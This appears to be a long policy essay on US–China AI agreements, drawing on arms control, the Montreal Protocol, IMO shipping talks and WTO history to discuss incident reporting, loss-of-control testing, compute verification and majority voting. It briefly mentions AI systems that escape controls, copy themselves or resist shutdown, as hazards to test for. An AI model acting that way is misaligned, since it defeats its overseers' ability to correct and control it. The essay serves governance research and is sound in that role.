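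Both governments would gain from reporting AI incidents to each other, which is presumably why they agreed to a channel in 2026. A deeper agreement might require each to report any serious incident within a day, explain what the system did and answer questions about it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) judges common protocols, including standards for reporting incidents, to be among the safer areas for rivals to work on, because a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. The two governments could agree on what counts as an incident, how large it must be to trigger a report and who receives the report, without showing each other their models.

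Nobody can count the incidents that a government fails to report. The victim may notice if an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, but if an agent escapes its controls inside a company's own data centre, the other government may never hear of it. Existing incident databases rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so they would record more incidents in a country where journalists and employees can speak freely. Washington might therefore feel that its own unreported incidents would come to light while Beijing's would not. A strictly worded obligation to report could still have little depth for a government that preferred to stay quiet.

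### Tests for loss of human control

Neither government wants an AI system that ignores its instructions, copies itself without permission or resists being switched off. They could therefore agree to test new models for this behaviour before release and hold back any that fail. That would be a strong obligation, because it could delay a valuable product.

Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation on testing riskier than cooperation on protocols. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers use techniques that draw out its best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. Joint testing may also give the other side access to the model. But they think it would be safer for rivals to jointly evaluate the systems that supervise and control AI than to evaluate the models directly. As a precedent, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs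 in the early 1960s for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, which were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

Sharing a test is much easier than checking that the other side has used it honestly. Unlike the existence of a missile, a test result depends on who ran the test and how hard they tried. A government could also submit a docile model for testing and run a different one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into confirming that the declared models and test results are genuine and confirming that nobody is using large amounts of computing power elsewhere. Inspectors would have to do both for a test to support a binding rule.

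Their report lists six largely separate ways to do this. One uses security features inside AI chips, two attach monitoring devices to the chips, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The last three need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work against a determined state. A capable cheat could probably circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, the United States and China could exchange tests for loss of control, but an agreement that made release depend on the results would rest largely on trust.

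### Large training runs

Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, so large training runs are the closest AI equivalent of the INF missiles. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says data centres can be inspected now, but the most demanding inspections, which would add destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring, are not yet feasible.

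Whether inspectors could find a secret data centre depends on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures size in units of the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip. The last column of the table gives a rough calculation of how long each facility would take to perform 10²⁵ operations, the legal maximum for a training run under one proposal. The calculation assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

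| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large plant, unusual for a building of its size | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like that of a hospital or hotel | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Like that of an ordinary commercial building | 8 years |

Satellites can find most facilities of 10,000 chips or more if nobody has tried to hide them, but smaller facilities are much harder to detect. How well satellites can catch violations therefore depends heavily on how strict the limit is. Other proposals set the maximum as high as 10²⁷ operations or as low as 10²⁴. A facility of 10,000 chips would need about eight years to exceed the higher limit, while 1,000 chips in an unremarkable building could exceed the lower one in a month.

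A government that wanted to cheat would also try to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that even a thorough search of ownership records would leave about a million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that states may spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

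Inspectors inside a declared data centre would see more than training runs, because the same chips may also serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces. Researchers are therefore looking for something like the sensor at the missile plant. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world instead of individual chips. This resembles watching a factory gate, but it is much newer than the methods INF inspectors used.

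A limit on training runs would also leave much of AI research untouched. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developing about half of them required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Better algorithms make a training run of a given size more productive, so the limit would have to fall over time, towards runs too small to detect.

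The larger obstacle at present is that neither government seems to want such a limit. Existing checks are also one-sided. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using enforcement of American export controls to test methods, such as remote video inspections of data centres, that could later support an international agreement. The methods might work for such an agreement, but Beijing has little reason to welcome inspections that Washington designed to enforce restrictions on China, and it would presumably want the same access to American data centres.

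Washington and Beijing are most willing to cooperate on incident alerts, where compliance is hard to check, and least willing to limit training runs, which are the easiest of the three subjects to count. None of the three yet meets the conditions as well as the missiles covered by the INF Treaty did in 1987.

### Unwilling, or unable to check?

Perhaps AI agreements are weak because nobody can check compliance, rather than because either government is unwilling. Both might accept a strict limit if each could be sure the other would keep it. This explanation is compatible with Underdal's law, since what a government will sign depends partly on how well it can check the other side. But it would change the remedy for a weak agreement, because better sensors could lead to stricter limits even if neither government changed its mind about AI.

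The best evidence for this explanation comes from governments that agreed on one weapon but not on another around the same time. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. According to Coe and Vaynman, Britain opposed the inspections needed for broader limits, partly because inspections would have shown how weak its defences were. In the late 1980s, the superpowers agreed on the INF missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons, which are hard to distinguish from civilian spacecraft.

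These comparisons do not settle the matter. The United States refused to let an anti-satellite treaty cover its Space Shuttle, so it may have cared more about its freedom in space than about verification. The INF Treaty is ambiguous evidence too, because new inspection methods and a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, arrived at about the same time. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two sides must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one.

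A state's refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of whether it is cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's account, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspections because he feared they would help the United States overthrow him. The US government took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. If China or the United States refused inspections of its data centres, the other might also wrongly conclude that it was cheating.

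Each government's response to obligations that are easy to check would be more informative. Anyone can see whether a company has published its test results or released a model to the public, so a government that rejects a mutual promise of this kind cannot be doing so because it is unable to monitor the other side. When Trump said in September 2026 that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, he talked about competition, not verification. That points towards unwillingness, though he might answer differently if China offered limits that Americans could verify.

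A government held back mainly by verification should also be keen to improve it. It would pay for research, let foreign experts test the results, and propose only inspections it could accept at home. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control. Washington and Beijing could try a similar experiment with one data centre each. If the monitoring worked without exposing secrets and one of them still refused to limit anything the monitoring could verify, it would be hard to blame the refusal on verification.

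## Montreal Protocol adjustments: majority decisions after a treaty is in force

Even an agreement on one subject can go out of date. A limit on training runs would have to fall as algorithms improved, and a list of safety tests would soon need new entries. If every change required both Washington and Beijing to consent, either could keep the original rules in place long after they had stopped working.

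Governments can avoid this by including a clause in the founding treaty that lets a majority change certain rules later. Hovi and Sprinz argue against Underdal's law by citing such a clause in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### The adjustment procedure

The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone. Governments signed a framework convention on the problem in 1985, but it didn't limit any chemical. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, according to the UN Environment Programme's short history, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012). They could agree to control only eight chemicals, with a 50% cut in CFCs and a freeze on halons, which are used to fight fires.

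Each country has a limit on its production and another on its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Governments choose how to meet the limits, and developing countries have extra years to meet them.

The negotiators knew that the science was changing quickly, so they gave the parties a way to tighten the limits without writing a new treaty. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), an adjustment goes through these steps:

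1. Expert panels assess the science, the available technology and the costs at least every four years. The parties must base any adjustment on these assessments.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties make "every effort" to reach consensus.
4. If those efforts fail, they may vote as a last resort. The adjustment needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the other countries that vote.
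5. An adjustment that passes binds every party, including those that voted against it.
6. It enters into force six months after the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's official records, notifies the parties, unless the decision sets another date.

Adjustments don't need ratification by parliaments, and governments can't opt out of them, so a change can become binding about a year after it is proposed. The Kyoto Protocol, which did need ratification, took about seven years to enter into force (Gehring 2007, *Treaty-Making and Treaty Evolution*).

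States accept majority decisions in advance when they join the treaty, which Gehring describes as assigning certain decisions to an institution. *The New International Law-Makers* (Wiersema 2023) describes a related practice in which conferences of the parties to environmental treaties take some decisions without every state's consent and give dissenters no way to opt out. A reluctant government can still refuse a clause allowing such decisions when the treaty is negotiated, but once it has accepted the clause, it cannot veto the decisions made under it.

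The original 1987 text, reproduced in EUR-Lex's *Montreal Protocol*, provided that the 50% limit on CFCs would apply unless a two-thirds majority decided otherwise. Opponents of the cut therefore had to win a vote to stop it. On this one point, the drafters reversed the burden of proof that Underdal had described.

### The change of voting rule in 1990

Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed two thirds of the votes, and the parties voting for it had to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. If four countries consumed 55% of the total, for example, they could together block an adjustment that every other party voted for.

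UNEP explains that this gave too much power to the largest users. In London in 1990, the parties replaced the consumption test with the separate majorities of developing and other countries. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* gives the exact words deleted and inserted. Because this changed the treaty itself, the parties needed an amendment, which governments had to ratify. According to Gehring, they sped this up by letting the amendment enter into force after 20 ratifications instead of the 38 required by the usual rule.

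The AI equivalent of the old test would be a share of computing power. If American data centres had more than half of the members' total, Washington could block any adjustment alone, while Beijing could not. Beijing seems very unlikely to sign a treaty with that rule. A rule requiring a majority in each of two groups of members would treat the two governments alike, but neither could veto an adjustment alone.

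### How adjustments changed two sets of limits

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. Those for methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers use on soil and exporters use on food, show how large the changes could be. The table gives the limits for developed countries as a percentage of their 1991 consumption, taken from UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, which also reproduces later decisions.

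| Years | Limit under the 1995 adjustment | Limit under the 1997 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1998 | 100% | 100% |
| 1999–2000 | 100% | 75% |
| 2001–2002 | 75% | 50% |
| 2003–2004 | 75% | 30% |
| 2005–2009 | 50% | 0 |
| From 2010 | 0 | 0 |

Under the 1995 schedule, a country could have consumed a total of 7.5 times its 1991 consumption over the eleven years from 1999 to 2009. The 1997 schedule allowed only 3.1 times that amount, a reduction of 59%. In 1995 developing countries had accepted only a freeze, starting in 2002. In 1997 they also accepted a 20% cut from 2005 and a limit of zero from 2015.

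These figures leave out some exemptions. The limits never covered methyl bromide that exporters use to treat goods for quarantine or before shipment, and the parties could allow more for uses they considered critical. The 1995 text restricted the critical-use exemption to agriculture. The 1997 decision loosened the exemption slightly by dropping that restriction, while making the overall schedule much stricter.

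The parties did something similar with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry adopted as less harmful substitutes for CFCs. A developed country's starting limit was its 1989 HCFC consumption plus a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption, which the 1995 adjustment lowered from 3.1% to 2.8%. In the current text, the limit falls to 65% of the starting level from 2004, 25% from 2010, 10% from 2015 and zero from 2020.

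Until 2030, however, a country may consume up to 0.5% of the starting level. In 1995 the parties restricted this remainder to servicing existing refrigerators and air conditioners. By 2018 they had also allowed it for servicing fire protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns. An adjustment can loosen a rule as well as tighten it, so majority voting is also a risk for governments that want strict limits.

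### What an adjustment cannot do

The parties can adjust the limits on a chemical only if it is already on the treaty's list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. *Montreal Protocol at 30* (Birmpili, 2018) describes how the parties used amendments to add chemicals and adjustments to phase them out faster. The list grew from eight chemicals to nearly a hundred.

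Ratification was slow. Gehring reports how many of the protocol's 188 parties each amendment bound in November 2004:

| Amendment | Parties bound | Share of all parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 175 | 93% |
| 1992 | 164 | 87% |
| 1997 | 121 | 64% |
| 1999 | 84 | 45% |

The newer amendments bound fewer parties, which suggests that most of the missing governments had delayed rather than refused. In the meantime, members had different obligations. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental treaties, warns of this kind of fragmentation. In an AI agency, it could mean that only the United States or only China had accepted inspections.

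Article 19 of the protocol also lets a party withdraw on a year's notice once it has been subject to the CFC controls for four years. An adjustment normally enters into force after six months, so an outvoted government could be bound by it for a while even if it gave notice at once. In practice, the stricter limits tend to start later. The 1997 adjustment changed nothing for methyl bromide until 1999, which would have given a government that objected time to withdraw.

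### Whether the possibility of a vote mattered

The parties seem never to have used the voting rule. UNEP wrote in 2012 that they had adopted all their decisions by consensus, and the only adjustment since then was in 2018.

The option to vote could have influenced the negotiations even if it was never used. Suppose nine countries are negotiating a further cut. The first would accept a cut of at most 10%, the second at most 20%, and so on up to 90% for the ninth. If all nine must agree, the largest cut they can adopt is 10%. If six votes are enough, they can adopt 40%, because six countries would accept a cut at least that large.

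Knowing this, the first country might join a consensus on 35% in return for a later deadline, since the others could otherwise adopt 40% and give it nothing. The minutes would record no vote, even though the voting rule had raised the cut from 10% to 35%. An absence of votes is therefore consistent with the rule having had a large effect, or with every country having wanted the cut anyway.

The UN climate talks offer some evidence that governments take an unused voting rule seriously. According to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, the draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort and drew on precedents including the ozone treaties. Grist reports that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies insisted on consensus instead. They presumably thought the possibility of a vote would weaken their position even if nobody called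 one.

On the other hand, the ozone negotiators may have had few determined opponents left to outvote. In 1986 an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, endorsed global limits, as did DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1987 governments considered halons so essential that they would agree only to a freeze, but five years later they agreed to eliminate halons in developed countries by 1994, because substitutes had arrived faster than expected. Gehring argues that a government could no longer use a lack of substitutes as an excuse once a joint assessment had shown that they existed. Developing countries also received money from a special fund.

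If the least enthusiastic government was becoming more enthusiastic, Underdal's law would predict stricter limits even without majority voting. The ozone record is good evidence that states will accept a majority clause for technical limits, but weak evidence that such a clause makes reluctant states accept stricter limits than they want.

The Montreal Protocol may also be too optimistic a precedent for AI. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a company that has to hold back its most capable model may have nothing comparable to sell.

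### Aviation standards and shipping rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) lets member states opt out of its standards. Under its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, a Council elected by the member states adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless a majority of member states disapprove. But a government that cannot or will not follow a standard may apply its own rule if it notifies ICAO of the difference.

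Letting governments notify differences from a standard is weaker than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, but governments may find it easier to accept. For an AI agency, it would at least show which governments did not require a listed test. But because the United States and China are rivals, if the United States notified a difference, China might do the same in response, and the standard would soon apply to neither of the countries that mattered most.

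The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, uses tacit acceptance. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025) explains that an amendment enters into force automatically after a set period unless enough states object. A government that does nothing therefore counts as accepting it. Several delegations want future amendments to require explicit acceptance, which means an amendment enters into force only after two thirds of the governments, representing at least half of the world's shipping tonnage, formally accept it.

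#### The dispute over shipping emissions

The IMO recently faced a determined opponent. In April 2025 its environment committee approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set a global standard for ships' fuel and charge ships for emissions above a limit. The vote was 63 to 16, with China and India in favour, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. The committee planned to adopt the framework formally in October.

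The United States tried to prevent that. In the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, four members of Trump's cabinet said he would not accept an environmental agreement that unfairly burdened the country. *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (Mcarthur, 2025) reported that on 10 October the administration said it was considering visa restrictions and other measures against countries that supported the framework. According to gCaptain, the administration also threatened tariffs and sanctions, especially against developing countries.

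At the October meeting, Saudi Arabia called for a vote on adjourning for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China and India now voted for delay. Japan and South Korea, which had supported the framework in April, abstained, as did Greece and Cyprus. IMO (2025) announced that its members would use the year to work towards consensus.

They did not reach one. In May 2026 a US State Department spokesman, quoted in Pigott's *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax* (2026), said that American diplomats had forced the IMO to negotiate on alternatives. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that on 30 November, the opening day of the next committee meeting, the IMO gave up the day it had reserved for adopting the framework.

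The meeting ended on 4 December without a vote on adoption, as ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports. Delegates instead approved an outline for a new text. Unlike the framework, the new text would at first set one schedule of emissions targets instead of two, with the numbers still to be negotiated, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It would also let a company that missed its target invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. The next talks are in April 2027.

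Most parties, including the European Union and China, still backed the original framework, according to Carbon Brief. But adopting an amendment requires two thirds of the votes, and the 49 governments that opposed the delay in 2025 were only 46% of those voting for or against it. According to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026), the IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, gives another reason for not forcing a vote: the organisation would need the losing side's cooperation to write the detailed guidelines and set up verification.

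Some governments also objected to the framework's content and to the committee's procedure, so the effect of American pressure is hard to isolate. Still, an 80% majority disappeared within six months of the first vote, and the threats probably contributed. Majority voting takes away a powerful state's formal veto but leaves it free to punish the governments that vote against it. A secret ballot might protect them somewhat, though a government that had publicly signed up to strict rules could hardly hide what it wanted.

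The kind of change also seems to have mattered. The Montreal adjustments changed dates and percentages in a system of controls the parties had already accepted. The shipping framework would have used a routine procedure to create the first global charge on greenhouse gas emissions, and by November 2026 some delegations were arguing that compulsory payments did not belong in that part of the treaty. Earlier that year, the same committee adopted a more familiar measure, the world's largest emission control area, without similar trouble, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Adopts World’s Largest Emission Control Area and Other Issues at MPEC*.

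### What a majority could adjust in an AI agreement

An AI agreement could likewise separate details that a majority may change from obligations that need new consent. The table shows one way to do this.

| Change | Procedure | Closest parallel in the Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Add a test for a danger the agreement already covers | Adjustment | A lower limit on a listed chemical |
| Require reports of smaller incidents | Adjustment, within a range fixed by the treaty | A lower limit on a listed chemical |
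| Update how much computing power a new chip counts for | Adjustment | A new estimate of how much ozone a chemical destroys |
| Cover a new danger | Amendment | A new chemical |
| Let inspectors into data centres | Amendment | A new kind of obligation |
| Limit training runs for the first time | Amendment | A new kind of obligation |
| Change the voting rule | Amendment | The London change of 1990 |

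The ozone treaty gives each chemical a weight according to the damage it does, and the parties may adjust the weights (third row). In 1995 they lowered the weight of methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. An agreement on AI chips would need similar weights, because a limit of 10,000 standard chips means little if a new chip does the work of five old ones. If the weights could change only by amendment, a company could get around the limit by buying newer hardware.

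The effect of an adjustment depends on the consequences the treaty attaches to it. Suppose members must exchange the results of every test on the list. Adding a test then requires some effort from a government and may cause it some embarrassment. But if companies may not release a model that fails a listed test, a vote to add one could keep an American product off the market. Washington might accept majority voting on the list in the first case and refuse it in the second, even with the same voting clause.

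A treaty can reduce this worry by limiting how far adjustments may go. For example, governments might at first have to report any AI incident that causes more than $100 million in damage. A majority could lower the threshold to $20 million but no further. Before signing, a government could then work out the worst result of losing every vote.

The Montreal timetable would be too slow for much of this. With six months' notice and another six months before entry into force, a new test would take effect a year after the model that made it necessary. An AI agency could shorten each period to a month, but governments would have less time to study a proposal, prepare their companies or withdraw.

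The agency could also adopt the reversed default of 1987. A panel of scientists would update the list of tests, and each update would apply unless two thirds of the members voted to reject it. But this would give the panel a good deal of power, and the two governments would probably fight over who sat on it.

#### A vote with two groups

Suppose the agency has 30 members, divided by level of development, as in the Montreal Protocol, into two groups of 15. This would put the United States in one group and China in the other. If every member votes, an adjustment needs 20 votes overall, including at least 8 from each group.

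| Votes in the US group | Votes in the Chinese group | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 21 | Fails, one vote short in the Chinese group |
| 12 | 8 | 20 | Passes |
| 11 | 8 | 19 | Fails, one vote short overall |

The first proposal has more support than the second but fails, because most of one group opposes it. To block an adjustment, the United States or China would need seven allies in its own group or ten across both groups. The rule would work much like a veto if most members of a group depend on its leading power for chips, trade or protection, because seven allies should then be easy to find. If the members are more independent, the leading power could be outvoted.

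The United States and China could even lose the same vote, since a vote of 12 plus 8 leaves ten members opposed and both countries could be among them. The adjustment would be legally valid but probably useless, because it would bind the two countries with the most advanced AI against their wishes. The treaty could prevent this by also requiring both countries' votes, but then Underdal's law would apply again, and the less willing of the two would decide every question.

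### Whether Washington or Beijing would sign, or obey

Neither the United States nor China objects to majority clauses on principle, since both belong to the Montreal Protocol and have accepted that other members may outvote them on ozone. But when the United States signed in 1987, the consumption test protected large users, and the biggest American producer of CFCs already supported limits. The United States therefore had much less to fear from a vote than it would have in an AI agency with a few dozen members.

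The current administration would be hard to persuade, because a clause that lets a majority tighten the rules later leaves the treaty open to the drift that Kratsios warned against. The clause could even reduce what Washington would accept at the start. A government might agree to exchange testing methods if it could veto every later change, but refuse if others could add to the list without its consent.

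China's record on shipping is harder to interpret. It voted for the framework in April 2025, voted for delay in October, and was among the framework's supporters by December 2026. That shows some willingness to let a majority make rules when China is part of it, but not how China would respond to losing a vote on its own AI companies.

An outvoted government might also ignore the result. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, argues that international law relies too heavily on consent, because any state can block a change that would benefit most of the others. To critics who worry about compliance under majority rule, he replies that states also break rules they have accepted, and that a rule can improve behaviour even if some states violate it, citing the laws of war. His reply is less reassuring for two rivals in AI, since each may comply only while the other does, as Guzman notes is the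 case with some arms control agreements.

Leaving a treaty is also a realistic option. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change took effect in January 2026, a year after the government gave notice.

The threat of exit limits a majority, but the majority can still impose adjustments that a government would have vetoed, as long as belonging to the agency remains worthwhile for that government. Suppose membership is worth 10 to the less willing government, and each of several adjustments would reduce that value by 3. If the government could veto adjustments, it would refuse the first. If it can only accept them or leave, it will accept three, because membership is then still worth 1, and leave after the fourth.

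This assumes that the government did not foresee the adjustments and, for that reason, refuse to join. The result also depends on how much the agency offers at the start. If the United States and China founded an agency that did nothing but pass on incident alerts, membership might be worth 2 to the less willing government, and the first adjustment that left it 3 worse off would make it leave.

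## Trading across issues and changing what happens without a deal

A government that would leave a thin agency might stay in one that offered it something on another subject. Underdal's law rules out such offers when governments set up an agency, because it assumes that they judge a proposal only on its own merits and that each goes back to acting alone if the talks fail. The first assumption no longer holds if negotiators make agreement on one issue depend on another (issue linkage), or offer money, technology or some other benefit in return for consent (a side payment). They can also change what happens to a government that refuses.

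### What a bundle can add

In the invented example with five items, only incident alerts and the exchange of testing methods passed. With inspection, A would have gained 5 and B would have lost 2. With technology access, B would have gained 5 and A would have lost 2. If the parties treat these two items as one package, each has a net gain of 3.

| Mandate | Total for A | Total for B | Joint total |
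|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and testing methods | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| The same plus inspection | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| The same plus technology access | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| The same plus inspection and technology access | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| All five items, including limits on development | 2 | 8 | 10 |

A could also pay B for inspection instead of giving it technology. Any payment worth between 2 and 5 would leave both better off.

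Limits on development would make A worse off by 4 and B better off by only 1, so no payment could make both accept them. A would want at least 4, and B would offer at most 1. B might still insist on a package of all five items, which A would prefer to no deal. But both would do better if they dropped the limits and A paid B 2, which would leave A with 4 and B with 9. Payments only move gains from one party to the other, so they can't justify including an item that lowers the joint total.

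Rivals are also more likely to accept a balanced package. In the earlier example, A subtracted 0.6 from its own gain for every unit that B gained, so it refused to exchange testing methods. The package of inspection and technology access gives each party 3, so its value to A is 3 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.2, which is enough for A to accept.

### Why such trades fail

One reason is distrust. Suppose A loses 2 by handing over the technology and gains 5 if B admits the inspectors, but A isn't sure that B will. The trade is worthwhile for A only if it thinks the chance of that is above 40%.

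Washington and Beijing each have some reason to doubt the other. Bessent said in September that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but lagging on $17 billion of other farm goods, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). American officials also complained about rare earth deliveries. Lim and Kok (2026) point out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that mistrust is an obstacle even to the alert system.

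The two sides may also deliver at different times. Chips keep working after a government has sent the inspectors home, so whoever supplies the chips takes the larger risk. Negotiators can reduce that risk by dividing the trade into stages. If A delivers the technology in ten equal batches, and B must admit inspectors after each one, A never risks more than a tenth of the technology at a time. Staging doesn't work for something like a chip design, which can't be taken back once it has been handed over.

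A trade across issues also requires one part of a government to give something up so that another part can get what it wants. In November the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on chips, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Trump acknowledged tension between the Treasury and Commerce over an earlier case. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company to avoid a "blow up" with China, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports.

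The Treasury's role could make a trade easier, because Bessent leads the talks with China on both AI and tariffs. But he doesn't control Congress, where the House has passed a bill on remote access to chips and senators have proposed giving Congress a review of export licences. Beijing might reasonably ask how long an American promise on chips would last.

### The ozone fund and the trade controls

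Governments used both payments and penalties in the Montreal Protocol. In the late 1980s China and India consumed few CFCs but expected to build many refrigerators. Neither had joined the treaty, and both were pivotal because their growth could have undone much of what the other countries achieved.

In London in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined, which in practice meant mainly China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

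The fund's design deals with some of the problems above. It pays for particular projects instead of handing over all the money at the start, and a committee with equal numbers from developing and industrialised countries approves them. The treaty also acknowledges that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on receiving the money and technology, so donors who stopped paying could expect less compliance. The United States dropped its opposition to a new fund shortly before the London meeting, and the parties added a clause so that the fund would not set a precedent for arrangements on other environmental problems.

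The trade controls meant that a country that stayed out of the treaty would lose suppliers and some of its customers. Under Article 4, members stop buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty and later stop selling to them. Members can also refuse products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Outsiders could escape the controls by showing that they complied with the treaty's limits, so the controls penalised a country for using the chemicals more than for refusing to sign.

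Every country eventually joined, but it is hard to tell how much the fund or the controls contributed, because both affected many of the same governments and cheap substitutes were spreading at the same time. The fund is a poor model for the central bargain over AI. Industrialised countries could estimate what it cost to convert a refrigerator factory and pay for it. Neither Washington nor Beijing needs the other's money, and no one could calculate how much would compensate either of them for losing a lead in AI.

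### From an understanding on HFCs to the Kigali Amendment

The Montreal Protocol also later gave the United States and China a way to cooperate on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which they had disagreed about. HFCs replaced many of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They are harmless to ozone but warm the climate. From 2009 the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed controlling them under the protocol. China, India and others resisted, partly because they thought greenhouse gases belonged in the climate talks.

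In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi met in Sunnylands, California, and agreed to work together on reducing HFCs through the ozone treaty's institutions. They left emissions accounting under the climate agreements, which partly met China's objection. In September they supported formal discussions that would also cover money, technology and the safety of substitutes. Neither government had yet accepted a limit.

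The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment three years later, in October 2016. They gave different groups of countries different schedules, measured against each group's own baseline:

| Group | Start | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | First cut in 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | Freeze in 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

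Developing countries also got help from the Multilateral Fund, and the amendment provides for trade controls on non-parties from 2033. Because it was an amendment and not an adjustment, each government had to ratify it. China did so in 2021 and the United States in 2022.

This is an encouraging precedent, since a vague understanding between two presidents led to binding limits on both countries. But the negotiators traded money and time for cuts in the same chemicals, without needing to bring in tariffs or military technology. They also had a treaty with a fund, a secretariat and more than twenty years of practice. The presidents who agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military AI had no comparable body to hand the work to. And American companies stood to sell some of the substitutes for HFCs, so the United States may not have had to give up much.

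### Closing the old trade agreement

Governments can also change what happens without a deal by taking away what the reluctant parties already have. *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg, 2009) explains how the United States and the European Community did this at the end of the talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO).

Under the GATT of 1947, each member had to offer all the others its lowest tariffs. Many developing countries benefited from this without opening their own markets much. They had also refused several of the new agreements that the United States and the European Community wanted. As long as the old GATT continued, they lost little by refusing.

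In 1991 American and European officials settled on a plan that they called "the power play":

1. The United States and the European Community would withdraw from the 1947 agreement, which would end their obligation to give its members their lowest tariffs.
2. They would sign a new agreement, GATT 1994, with the same substance but a separate legal existence.
3. They would extend its benefits only to countries that accepted all the WTO's multilateral agreements.

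A country that refused the package would then lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets, so it might sign even if it would rather have kept the old GATT.

This is close to Gruber's go-it-alone power, but here the powerful states also left an institution that the others were still using. Steinberg had argued more generally in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) that when governments bargain within the rules, consensus produces fairly balanced results that leave everybody better off. When they use power from outside the rules, he argued, a formal consensus can hide a lopsided result that leaves some of them worse off. The WTO's founding members all consented, but their consent is little evidence of whether they preferred the new organisation to the old one.

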